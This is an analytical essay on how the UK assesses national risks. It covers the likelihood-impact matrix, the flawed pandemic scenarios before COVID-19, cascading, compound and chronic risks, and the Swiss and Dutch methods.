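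Some organisations break ties by multiplying the two scores. The published British method does not include this step, and on these scales it would introduce another error. Each extra point of likelihood or deaths represents about five times as much, so the scores should be added. A risk that scores 3 for both has about the same expected deaths as one that scores 5 for deaths and 1 for likelihood, provided the deaths in the second are not far above 1,000. Multiplying gives 9 for the first risk and 5 for the second, which pushes severe but unlikely risks down the list.

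The House of Lords committee found that the process as a whole was already biased against such risks. Officials chose which risks to include by their chance of happening within the two-year window, so an event expected once in several centuries could easily be left out. Dr Piers Millett warned the committee that people get "caught up in the likelihood" and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to set aside. Governments also had little incentive to spend money on a disaster that would probably not happen while they were in office.

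The five-year window has reduced this bias for accidents and natural hazards, but the UK government's 2026 guide still shows signs of it. Comparing its matrix with the 2025 edition suggests that a civil nuclear accident and a radiation release from overseas still have the top impact score and a low likelihood. Neither is on the guide's list of the most significant risks, while heatwaves, which have a lower impact and a higher likelihood, are. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, since the list also includes large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which appear to share a cell with the two nuclear accidents. Officials seem to have used some further judgement, but the guide says only that they based the list on likelihood and impact.

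### What the matrix is useful for

The best defence of the matrix is that a risk's approximate position is often enough for the matrix's intended uses. According to the UK government's 2023 register, these are to let users compare risks and to inform contingency planning. The matrix was never meant to settle budgets. A hospital manager who sees a pandemic and a national power outage in the top row has good reason to check staffing plans and generators, and more precise estimates of the expected deaths would not change that decision.

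A common scale also helps departments to challenge each other. Without one, health officials could call a pandemic "severe" and energy officials could say the same of a power cut, and nobody would know whether they meant the same thing. Once both must give scores, an expert panel can ask why one deserves a 5 and the other a 4. The discussion may be more useful than the final score, because it reveals assumptions that departments would otherwise leave unstated.

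This defence works only if people use the matrix in this limited way. Vallance cautioned decision-makers against deciding how much attention a risk should get directly from its position. The UK government's 2026 guide is less cautious, telling businesses and emergency planners that the standard scales let them compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions. "Accurately" is too strong, given the tied scores, the different time periods and the open-ended top band.

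A spending decision also requires information that the matrix does not contain, such as what a measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose £50 million could either eliminate Risk A or reduce the chance of B's million-death outcome from 0.1% to 0.075%. Eliminating A would prevent 220 expected deaths, while reducing B would prevent 250. If the same money could reduce B's chance only to 0.09%, it would prevent 100 expected deaths, and eliminating A would be the better choice, even though both risks would have the same positions on the matrix as before.

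## What COVID-19 showed about the pandemic scenarios

When COVID-19 reached the UK in early 2020, the government had two scenarios for a new human disease: an influenza pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and an outbreak of a different infection that killed a few hundred. COVID-19 fell between them. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. That is true, but the choice of disease was only one of several mistakes, and probably not the most harmful.

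### The two scenarios

Hallett took the figures below from the classified assessments. "Casualties" are people who suffer harm but survive.

| Year | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population ill, 750,000 deaths | 2,000 casualties, 200 deaths |
| 2016 | Half the population (30 million) ill, 750,000 deaths | 2,000–10,000 casualties, 101–1,000 deaths |
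| 2019 | Half the population (32.8 million) ill, 820,000 deaths | 2,000 casualties, 200 deaths |

The influenza scenario still dated from before swine flu, and its death toll rose in 2019 only because the population figure did. The 2019 emerging-disease scenario had about 1 casualty for every 33,000 people. Officials had modelled it on SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. The UK had four SARS cases and no deaths. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland followed the UK government's method, so their assessments had the same gaps.

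Officials had a numerical likelihood for pandemic influenza but not for an emerging disease. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in July 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the 20th century. That comes to about 14% over five years. On emerging diseases, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, said in February 2013 that such an event was "likely" and "probable" but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further.

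Hancock's briefing paired the annual chance of any influenza pandemic, 3%, with the death toll of a very severe one, 750,000. The 3% was based on three pandemics that killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK. Multiplying 3% by 750,000 gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, but the three actual tolls average about 2,700 a year over a century. Population growth explains some of the gap, but not most of it. If officials scored the classified entry in the same way, they gave a very severe pandemic the likelihood of a pandemic of any severity.

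A much smaller figure, 100 deaths, became better known after the pandemic. The House of Lords committee wrote in 2021 that the death toll had far surpassed the "100 fatalities" the government had projected, and cited the 2017 public register. That figure almost certainly came from the emerging-disease entry, since it is just below the 2016 classified range for that risk, and the influenza figure was thousands of times larger. The committee was right that the entry was far too low. But "projected" is the wrong word for a planning assumption, and a reader could easily conclude that the government expected a pandemic to kill 100 people, when it had been planning for one that killed 750,000.

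### Which scenario was too small

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19. That is about 1,100 times the number in the 2019 emerging-disease scenario, but just over a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

The influenza scenario left out the effect of any response, whereas the recorded COVID-19 toll came after lockdowns and vaccines, so a fairer comparison is with a COVID-19 epidemic that nobody tried to stop. Hallett puts the share of infected people who died at 0.67% to 1.18%. If 80% of 67 million people had caught the virus, that would mean roughly 360,000 to 630,000 deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death rate, but it would have had to reach about 1.5% for the total to reach 820,000.

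COVID-19 was also less deadly per case than either scenario. The influenza scenario assumed that 2.5% of patients would die, and the emerging-disease scenario about 9%, close to the rate for SARS. Officials badly underestimated how many people would catch an emerging disease. The claim that the scale was underestimated is therefore true of the emerging-disease entry but not of the influenza entry, at least for deaths.

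Officials had not fully assessed the economic cost of restrictions on the scale of those used against COVID-19, because they had not expected to impose them. Each wave in the influenza scenario lasted 15 weeks, while some COVID-19 restrictions lasted until May 2022. Output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, and the government's estimated spending on the pandemic exceeded £376 billion.

A national death toll also gives little information about who is most at risk. The 2019 influenza assessment had a short section on vulnerable groups, but officials gave little thought to anything beyond age and existing illness. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in deprived areas and some ethnic minorities died at significantly higher rates.

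### The wrong disease

The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza. Officials believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Some of it would have, since a plan for mass staff absence or extra mortuary space is useful whatever the virus. But influenza antivirals do not treat a coronavirus, and Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that influenza had proved "an imperfect model for Covid-19".

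A coronavirus pandemic was too likely for officials to have left it out on grounds of low probability. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded a risk only if it had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, and in 2019 they lowered that threshold. Coronaviruses had caused three large outbreaks since 2002, one of SARS and two of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious disease, said in 2023 that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Hindsight made that easier to say, but some warnings came before the pandemic. In September 2019, for example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a report on preparing for a pandemic of a high-impact respiratory disease.

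The gap seems to have come from how officials handled missing information. The advisory committee had declined to give an impact figure, so the health department took one from SARS, the last event for which it had data. SARS stayed small partly because few people carried it without symptoms, which made it possible to find patients and isolate them. If officials had changed that one assumption, their scenario would have described a coronavirus that contact tracers could not easily contain and that could cause a pandemic.

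Hallett agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities. She argues that it should carry less weight because governments must also plan for unlikely events. The missing coronavirus scenario is weak evidence for this, because officials never estimated how likely a coronavirus pandemic was. Even a cautious guess of 1% over five years would have been 200 times the threshold used in 2014 and 2016, so paying more attention to likelihood would have helped to get the scenario included.

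### Milder and likelier pandemics

Officials did very little planning for other versions of either scenario. The 2011 strategy called for plans for both milder and severe pandemics, and included a table of responses to mild, moderate and high-impact outbreaks. Hallett found the table too vague to use. For a widespread outbreak, it described hospitals as able to provide only emergency services, but not what anyone should do about it.

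After swine flu, critics worried that planning for a severe pandemic had led to an excessive response to a mild one. In 2020 the problem was different. Planners had not prepared intermediate scenarios, so ministers had to decide in a few weeks, without earlier analysis, which measures COVID-19 justified. Hallett suggests that planners should have considered diseases that killed from 0.01% to 10% of patients and decided which measures each would justify. Closing schools for months might be unreasonable for a disease at the bottom of that range and obviously right for one at the top. COVID-19 was somewhere in the middle, where the decision is hardest.

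This mistake explains less of the harm than the others, though. A country that was really ready for 820,000 deaths should have coped better with a less deadly disease, but officials had a flawed idea of what being ready meant.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

The influenza scenario reasonably left out countermeasures, since planners need to know what an epidemic would do unchecked to judge how much an intervention would help. But the government then treated the unmitigated epidemic as something it could only manage.

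The 2011 strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread, and that planners could not rely on local restrictions to delay it. It kept the 2010 planning figure of 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths and aimed to "cope with" that many over as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half in the worst three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on people following its advice voluntarily. The strategy said it was uncertain how well mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, would work. It did not mention suppression, which means cutting contact between people so sharply that infections fall.

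In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The government therefore had one scenario for a huge epidemic that nobody could stop and another for a small outbreak that contact tracers had already stopped, but none for a huge epidemic that the country might be able to stop with enough effort. The two impact scores were also hard to compare, because one measured the harm before any response and the other measured the harm after a successful response.

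Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in saying so, because he was in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, and Hallett names him among those responsible for it. But he is probably right. If the influenza plan had included ways to slow transmission, such as mass testing and tracing, officials could have used much of it against a coronavirus, whereas a coronavirus plan that accepted the deaths as unavoidable would have helped little.

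Sir Christopher Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, partly agreed with this criticism. He said officials had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a practical plan for when everything else failed. Governments can do both, just as a hospital can prevent fires and still practise evacuating its wards.

The problem was known before 2020. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Prime Minister that officials used the national assessment fairly well to plan how to handle emergencies, but only patchily to decide how to prevent them. He raised the matter with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and later told the Inquiry that he was beginning to sound "like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but did not want this to make the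 document less agile.

### From scenario to capability

A good scenario is of little use if nobody makes the plans it calls for. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the national risk assessments that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan but received nothing, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed. She found only two interim plans by public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014 that was for internal use only.

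The country did have some of the right skills. NHS England ran a programme for high consequence infectious diseases, dangerous infections that need a specialist response. Testing, tracing and isolating patients was routine for these diseases, but the people planning for them worked separately from the people planning for a pandemic, and nobody prepared to expand contact tracing to a national scale. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic either. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant only a minor update. They had not made that update when COVID-19 arrived, and the government then abandoned the strategy almost at once.

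Hallett suggests that assessors start from a risk and identify the capabilities needed to prevent or respond to it. They would then start from the capabilities the country has, or can reasonably expect to have, and work out how much risk remains. For example, if the UK could test and trace millions of people, the same virus would kill fewer people, so the estimated impact should be lower. This would show ministers what they gain by paying for a capability. But it would also let a department lower its own score by claiming a capability that exists only on paper, as the SARS plan apparently did, so somebody outside the department would have to test the claim first.

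### A known worst case in early 2020

In November 2025 Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, turned to what ministers did once the virus had appeared. By then the first two mistakes no longer applied. Ministers knew which disease they faced, and all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would be infected and a great many people would die. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, quotes the report's finding that the government had received "clear advice" about this. (The 80% counts everyone infected, while the 50% in the influenza scenario counts only people with symptoms. If a third of infected people had no symptoms, the two figures would be almost the same.)

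The governments still did not act urgently. Scientific advisers had realised that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than official reports suggested, and that it had spread to other countries. The UK's system for testing and tracing clearly could not handle a pandemic. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". Stricter measures came on 16 March and a full lockdown on 23 March, by which time, in her view, the governments had left themselves no choice. According to the evidence she cites, locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Nobody can check this estimate directly, but it suggests how much the death toll depended on what governments did.

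The label "worst case" may have contributed to the delay. When planners first write such a scenario, it is severe and fairly unlikely, as readers would expect from the name. As the evidence changes, the scenario can become likely while its name and numbers stay the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that in January there was a 10% chance of the virus spreading widely in the UK and, if it did, an 80% chance of something close to the worst case unless the government intervened. The overall chance without intervention was then 8%, and it rose to 80% once the virus was spreading widely. A minister who read the scenario before and after that change would see no difference, although it had gone from unlikely to the most likely result of doing nothing.

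Planners could reach the 80% figure without combining several pessimistic assumptions, which critics complained they had done in the swine flu scenarios. The simplest mathematical model of an epidemic assumes that everyone mixes evenly, nobody starts out immune and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people eventually infected, z, then satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the average number of people that each case infects at the start. If R is 2, z is about 0.8. Real populations do not mix evenly, so the true share would probably be lower, and officials may have reached their figure in another way.

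This account of the label is an inference, and Hallett gives a different explanation. She blames a failure to grasp the danger, a lack of leadership from the top and misleading assurances that the UK was well prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* attributes some of those assurances to the Department of Health and Social Care. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also mentions a lack of information, which fairly excuses some of the early hesitation but is a weaker excuse for the whole of February. The label was probably a minor cause at most. Officials could still fix it easily by giving the current probability each time they repeat the scenario, and by calling it "what will happen if we do not act" once that is true.

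Ministers made a similar mistake later, when they had far more experience. Their advisers repeatedly identified a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet Hallett found that no government had a detailed contingency plan for one. When Omicron arrived in late 2021, infections soared. She concluded that the results would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective, or if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Officials had already identified the danger and judged it serious, so better scenarios would not have been enough.

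### Whether it was reasonable to expect more

Hallett concluded that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak, on a pandemic scale, foreseeable. She therefore rejected the description of COVID-19 by several witnesses and government departments as a "black swan", a catastrophe too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted the date or the exact virus, but planners can write a scenario without knowing either.

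Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team that produced the assessments from 2016 to 2020, said that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to events. She also said that her team did not realistically have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. A small team does have to limit how many it writes, but the government needed only one more to fill the gap between 1,000 deaths and 750,000, and it would not have needed a separate stockpile for each scenario. Sir Patrick Vallance also thought it impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, and he recommended generic capabilities instead. That is close to Hammond's approach, but it works only if someone checks that the capabilities can be expanded. Contact tracing, for example, could not be expanded in 2020.

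The most careful defence came from two of the Inquiry's own expert witnesses, Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer. They said that COVID-19 was unprecedented in recent times and that it would not be reasonable to expect the UK to be "fully prepared" for an epidemic of that size caused by an unknown pathogen. Hallett agreed, and accepted that preparedness has proper limits and that a false alarm can do more harm than the outbreak it warns of. But she said that a government could still make large improvements without preparing fully, and that it has to avoid both complacency and overreaction.

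Her answer is persuasive because many of the missing preparations would have required few resources. Officials could have worked out in advance when they would close schools, how closures would affect children and how schools would reopen. This planning would have taken some months of staff time, and most of it would have been useful whether the virus was influenza or something else.

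## Compound, slow and unlisted events

A pandemic scenario may assume that a certain share of nurses falls ill. If the government also closes schools, some healthy nurses have to stay at home with their children, and hospitals lose more staff than the scenario allowed for. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of its 2021 review of the NSRA, mentions school closures as one reason a scenario can underestimate harm. The register scores each risk on its own, so its scores largely leave out effects like this.

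### How one hazard affects another

Drawing partly on work by the British Geological Survey, the Royal Academy of Engineering describes three ways in which hazards can be related.

One hazard can trigger another. Storms Arwen and Eunice, for example, left thousands of homes without electricity in the winter of 2021–22, according to the Cabinet Office's online register entry *Regional failure of the electricity network*. A series of such triggers is called a cascade. Severe weather might cause a flood that damages electrical equipment, and the resulting power cut might disconnect telephone and internet providers.

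A hazard can also make another more likely without directly causing it, which the Academy calls amplification. For example, a wildfire can strip a hillside of the plants that hold its soil, making a landslide more likely when heavy rain comes, even if that is months later.

A compound event occurs when two hazards coincide and cause more harm than they would if they happened separately. The Academy's example is a flood in an area that already has a disease outbreak. People who leave flooded homes may crowd into a shelter, where the infection spreads faster.

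Two hazards can be related in more than one way. An ice storm can cause a power cut by bringing down power lines, and the cold then makes the power cut more dangerous because people lose their heating when they most need it.

### What two separate entries hide

Suppose that a flood and a regional power cut each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year (the figures are invented). If the two are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 10% × 10% = 1%, or about once every 100 years. If half of all flood years also have a power cut, the chance is 10% × 50% = 5%, or about once every 20 years.

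The flood and the power cut each have a 10% chance in either case, so their register entries would be the same whether the events were independent or closely related.

This matters only if the combined harm differs from the sum of the separate harms. If each event kills 20 people and the two together kill 40, the expected deaths are 4 a year in both cases, and the separate entries give the right total. But suppose the two together kill 500, because the pumps stop and nobody can call an ambulance.

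| | Only one event | Both events | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% × 20 = 3.6 | 1% × 500 = 5 | 8.6 |
| Related | 10% × 20 = 2 | 5% × 500 = 25 | 27 |

A reader who added up the separate entries would still get 4. That is about half the true figure if the events are independent and less than a sixth if they are related.

Officials could list the combination as a separate risk. To score its likelihood, they would need to know how often the two events occur together, which neither of the original entries records. A yearly chance of 1% becomes about 4.9% over five years, which scores 3 on the register's scale, while a yearly chance of 5% becomes about 22.6%, which scores 4.

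A flood and a power cut may be related because the flood caused the power cut or because a single storm caused both. Anyone trying to reduce the risk needs to know which, since a wall around a substation keeps out floodwater but does not stop the wind from bringing down cables.

Attacks can be even more closely related, because an attacker can choose to carry out several at once. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the register should explore such combinations. Its example was an attack on a NATO member that coincided with crippling cyber attacks on Britain's electricity and telecommunications networks and the release of a biological agent in London. If these three events were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million. If one enemy planned them together, and half of its attacks on a NATO member included the other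 two, the chance would be 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high.

### What the House of Lords committee found

The House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the government's process failed to account for interconnected, cascading and chronic risks. Its members checked their conclusions against a restricted version of the NSRA, so the criticism applies to the assessment itself and cannot be explained by omissions from the public register.

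The committee worried most about society's reliance on electricity and the internet, and about how much essential networks depend on one another. Severe space weather, for example, could disable satellite navigation, the internet, communications and power supplies for weeks or longer. The committee wanted the government to stop preparing for individual scenarios in isolation and to build "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with many kinds of shock, including unexpected ones.

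The Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people and organisations with a stake in the assessment and reached a similar view. It recommended that departments work together to map the connections between risks and between the plans for responding to them. Connections between plans matter because emergency services need roads and telephones, so one hazard can weaken the response to another.

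Today's scenarios do include some knock-on effects. In the UK government's 2026 guide, for example, a national power outage rapidly stops water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. A department can trace the effects of its own risk more easily than it can trace a consequence back to all its possible causes. Suppose that a flood, a storm, a cyber attack and an equipment fault each have an independent 2% chance of cutting off a town's power within five years. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Each cause would score 3 for likelihood, while the loss of power would score 4. A hospital manager cares mainly about the combined chance, which none of the four entries would show.

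### The ash cloud of 2010

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of British airspace for about six days. The public register did not list volcanic ash. The House of Lords committee later used the eruption as a case study.

Icelandic volcanoes erupt every few years, so low probability doesn't explain the gap well. The disruption came from a combination of circumstances. Meltwater from the ice above the volcano helped shatter the magma into fine ash, which the wind carried towards Britain and the rest of Europe. Under aviation rules, pilots were to avoid ash altogether, so even a thin cloud grounded them. Britain has no active volcanoes, so officials who thought of volcanoes mainly as a danger to people living nearby would have had little reason to list an eruption.

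Flights resumed after regulators and engine manufacturers agreed on a concentration of ash that engines could tolerate. They could have done much of that work before the eruption if somebody had asked them.

The government added volcanoes to the register afterwards. The 2012 edition included two kinds of eruption, explosive ones that send out ash, as in 2010, and ones that release large amounts of gas, as Laki in Iceland did in 1783–84. The 2020 edition placed volcanic eruptions in the middle of its five levels of impact, as the matrix reprinted by the Royal Academy of Engineering shows.

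Adding the gas eruption was the more useful change, because it made officials consider something worse than the event they had just experienced. But neither addition helps with the next unlisted risk. A plan for the sudden closure of British airspace, whatever the cause, would have covered part of the 2010 emergency, such as bringing home stranded travellers and finding other routes for urgent medical supplies. Regulators would still have had to find out how much ash an engine could take.

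### Blackouts and linked scenarios

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, in what the UK government's guide describes as a cascading voltage surge. In such a failure, the voltage on part of the network rises too high and some power stations disconnect to protect their equipment. If those stations were helping to hold the voltage down, it rises further and more stations disconnect. The network can collapse within seconds, before operators can intervene.

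In the British register, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* already described a nationwide loss of power that could severely disrupt all other critical systems. Great Britain had never had one, so the entry cited a blackout in South America in 2019. According to the guide, the 2026 register takes account of what officials learned from the blackout in Spain and Portugal, but the guide does not explain which assumptions they changed. The scores are little help in working this out, because the national outage already had the highest impact score in 2025.

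The eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 edition are probably extra versions of risks already on the matrix rather than, as the name suggests, chains of events like those in Spain and Portugal. Five risks on the matrix are split into lettered versions, which make up 13 entries, eight more than if each risk had only one. Planners can't learn from several versions of one risk what happens when two different risks coincide.

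The guide leaves much of that work to the organisations that read it. It advises businesses and infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. This is sensible, because a water company knows its own pumps better than the Cabinet Office does. But each company sees only its own part of a cascade, and it may not pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

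A fire at the North Hyde electrical substation in west London in March 2025 closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. The government acknowledged, in a response quoted in Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure*, that no cross-sector rule required operators of critical infrastructure to keep running through a power disruption. Officials can describe a cascade of failures accurately in the register and still have no way to make anyone stop it.

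### Risks with no starting date

A chronic risk such as biodiversity loss is already happening, so it fits poorly in a register of possible events. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that chronic risks also confused local planners who used the NSRA. It recommended that the government assess these risks in a separate but linked process.

The UK's 2023 register left out chronic risks, and the Cabinet Office said it was setting up a new process for them. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, in the trade press, regretted their absence and complained that the word "cascading" appeared only twice. The word count is weak evidence that the register neglected cascades, since a scenario can describe one without using the term, but the complaint about chronic risks was fair. The government published its first Chronic Risks Analysis on 8 July 2025.

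The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose the 26 risks in consultation with experts inside and outside government. The list runs from plant pests to artificial intelligence. The UK government describes three stages in the work:

1. Analysts gathered published evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge it.
2. They used existing government scenarios, or held workshops where none existed, to explore how the risk might develop.
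3. They mapped which chronic and acute risks affect each other, in which direction, and whether the effect makes the other risk worse or better.

One of the 26, end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because officials are still reviewing it.

The analysis compares how the risks are connected. It gives no likelihood or impact scores, so it does not rank them by expected harm. "Challenges to international institutions" directly affects more risks and vulnerabilities than any other risk, because countries that cannot cooperate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism or organised crime. State threats have the most connections in total, including effects on 11 acute risks. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. The government concludes that this dominance needs its own measures, because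 progress on other risks would do little to reduce it.

Counting connections is a reasonable way to find problems that several departments should tackle together, but it is a poor measure of importance. Suppose one chronic risk raises the likelihood of ten different accidents from 1% to 1.1% each, while another raises the likelihood of a single, equally harmful accident from 1% to 5%. The first risk has ten times as many connections but adds only one percentage point in total, while the second adds four. The count also depends on how officials divide up the list. If they split terrorism into three risks, everything that affects terrorism would gain two connections without becoming any more dangerous.

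Planners therefore need estimates of how strong the most important connections are, and some exist. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050, an increase of about 27%. The UK government now requires departments to show how chronic risks affect an acute risk each time they update it. This is the link that the Academy asked for, although it is much easier to show that a connection exists than to estimate its strength.

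A scenario can also cover a slow change and the emergency it leads to. In a UKHSA (2026) scenario, a series of warm summers in continental Europe allows a mosquito species to establish itself in London and the ports of the south coast. People then catch dengue fever in the UK for the first time, and some need hospital treatment. Because the scenario ends in a definite event, analysts could assess its likelihood and impact and write a response plan, as they would for any other outbreak.

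### Too many combinations to list

The obvious objection is that nobody could assess every combination. The 95 entries in the 2026 register make 4,465 possible pairs and 138,415 possible groups of three. An expert panel that spent one hour on each pair, for 40 hours a week, would need more than two years to assess the pairs alone, and many of the entries would have changed by then.

Studying even a few connections takes a lot of data. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a model built for the National Infrastructure Commission that simulates how failures in the electricity and digital networks spread to water, road and rail. Nobody had adequate records of which assets depended on which, so in most cases the modellers assumed that an asset relied on others nearby. If a pumping station drew its power from a substation further away, the model would show the failure spreading to the wrong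 place.

The usual reply is that planners can avoid the problem by preparing for common consequences, such as a loss of electricity, because there are far fewer of these than combinations of causes. The Academy's list has about a dozen, including deaths, injuries, displaced people, disrupted services and environmental damage. Assessors at chemical plants already work like this to some extent, asking what would happen if a dangerous process went out of control, whether the trigger was a hurricane or a broken valve. The UK government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. This approach also gives some protection against risks that nobody has listed, as a plan for closed airspace would have done in 2010.

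The reply is largely right, but planners still have to decide how much of each consequence to prepare for. Suppose a region owns 100 mobile generators, and its flood plan and its cyber attack plan each require 80. Each plan looks sound on its own, but if both events happen in the same week, the region is 60 generators short. Planners can discover this without a scenario for the combination by asking what would happen if demand were twice as high as in the worst single event. But to decide whether 60 more generators are worth the money, they need to know whether the two events coincide once in 100 years or once in 20. They therefore still have to estimate how the risks are related, though only for events that draw on the same equipment.

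Some preparations also depend on the cause. A generator keeps a hospital running after a flood cuts the power, but preventing the power cut requires knowing that floodwater can reach the substation. A stockpile of influenza antivirals was no use against COVID-19.

Planning for common consequences is therefore a good default, and officials can add a short list of combinations to it. They can dismiss most pairs quickly, since an outbreak of African swine fever, for example, has little to do with a failure of satellite navigation. Pairs deserve study if they share a cause or an attacker, or if they need the same responders at the same time. The Academy suggests basing emergency exercises on the risks with the most connections. Exercises would be better still if they combined events where one disables the response to the other, such as a flood and a blackout that cuts off the rescue teams' telephones.

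## Alternatives to the single scenario, and what governments have adopted

Partly because of compound events, Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, recommended in July 2024 that the UK's four governments adopt an approach to risk assessment that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case ..." and covers a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. The approach would also take account of prevention, the combined effects of different risks, long-term risks, harm to vulnerable people and what the country can actually do in an emergency.

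In its 2021 review, the Royal Academy of Engineering had already suggested a bigger change, ranking risks by how well prepared the country is for them instead of by how likely they are. The UK has since adopted parts of both ideas.

### What extra scenarios would add

The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that assessors describe several plausible versions of each serious risk, including the worst case, mainly because different versions can require different staff, equipment or decisions. Planners often assume that a plan for a severe event will also work for a milder one. The Academy wanted assessors to challenge that assumption, which the response to swine flu in 2009 had shown can be wrong.

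One of the Academy's examples came from National Grid's electricity system operator, which published four scenarios for energy supply and demand up to 2050. They differ in how fast the country cuts its carbon emissions and how much people change the way they live. An engineer deciding where to build a power line now can look for a route that would be useful in all four scenarios, or at least one that nobody would greatly regret in any of them. The same reasoning works for pandemics. Laboratories that can test for a new virus are useful whether it kills 0.1% of patients or 10%, but temporary hospitals are needed only if the disease is severe, so planners could choose the sites in advance and delay building until they know more.

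A second scenario also makes it harder to attach a likelihood to the wrong event. In an invented example, a mild pandemic that kills 5,000 people has a 15% chance of happening over five years, and a severe one that kills 300,000 has a 2% chance. The expected deaths are 750 + 6,000 = 6,750. An official who writes only the severe scenario, and then asks how likely "a pandemic" is, will get 17%. Multiplying that by 300,000 gives 51,000 expected deaths, more than seven times the correct figure. Officials seem to have made this mistake with influenza before COVID-19. If the assessment includes both scenarios, somebody has to divide the 17% between them.

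Writing three scenarios for each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would take more work, because each of the 285 scenarios would need evidence, scores and expert review. Officials could limit this work by writing extra scenarios only for the most severe risks.

More seriously, a department short of money could prepare only for the mildest scenario and still claim to be following the assessment. To prevent this, ministers would have to state which scenario each plan must meet, as Hine recommended after swine flu.

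### Switzerland and the Netherlands

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection describes three versions of each hazard in its national risk analysis: considerable, major and extreme. A considerable event is clearly worse than an everyday emergency. A major event is severe, but people can easily imagine a worse one. An extreme event is only just imaginable in Switzerland. Like British officials, the Swiss analysts still have to use judgement when they apply their definitions, but readers can compare the three versions to see how severe an event the analysts consider extreme.

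Only the major version counts towards the Swiss ranking. For the 2020 edition, analysts assessed 44 hazards in this way. They estimated how often each major event would happen or, for deliberate attacks, how plausible it was. They then measured the harm on twelve indicators, from deaths to loss of trust in the state, converted each into Swiss francs and added them up. A long electricity shortage in winter and an influenza pandemic ranked among the largest risks.

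Adding up the harm in francs gives more weight to a disaster that does every kind of damage, which a highest-score rule does not. But it requires putting a price on a death or on lost trust, and people can reasonably disagree about how much.

Swiss planners get a range of scenarios for each hazard, but the ranking depends on only one of them and still leaves out the extremes. If Swiss analysts assessed a hazard like Risk B in the earlier example, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, they would describe that outcome in the hazard's file as the extreme version, but it would not affect the hazard's rank.

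In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and government agencies writes the scenarios, with no fixed number for each hazard. It chooses events serious enough to disrupt Dutch society by damaging a national interest, such as physical safety or the economy. Each scenario gets its own scores and its own place on the chart. An early Dutch assessment plotted a mild influenza pandemic and a severe one separately, so readers could see how their likelihood and harm differed.

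The Dutch method makes it harder to compare whole hazards. If analysts split one threat into five scenarios, each can look less likely than another threat assessed as a single scenario, even when at least one of the five is more likely to happen than that other threat.

| Country | Scenarios for each risk | How officials fix the severity | What they rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Usually one | The worst plausible version | That scenario |
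| Switzerland | Three | Definitions of considerable, major and extreme | The major scenario |
| Netherlands | One or more | Serious enough to disrupt society | Every scenario |

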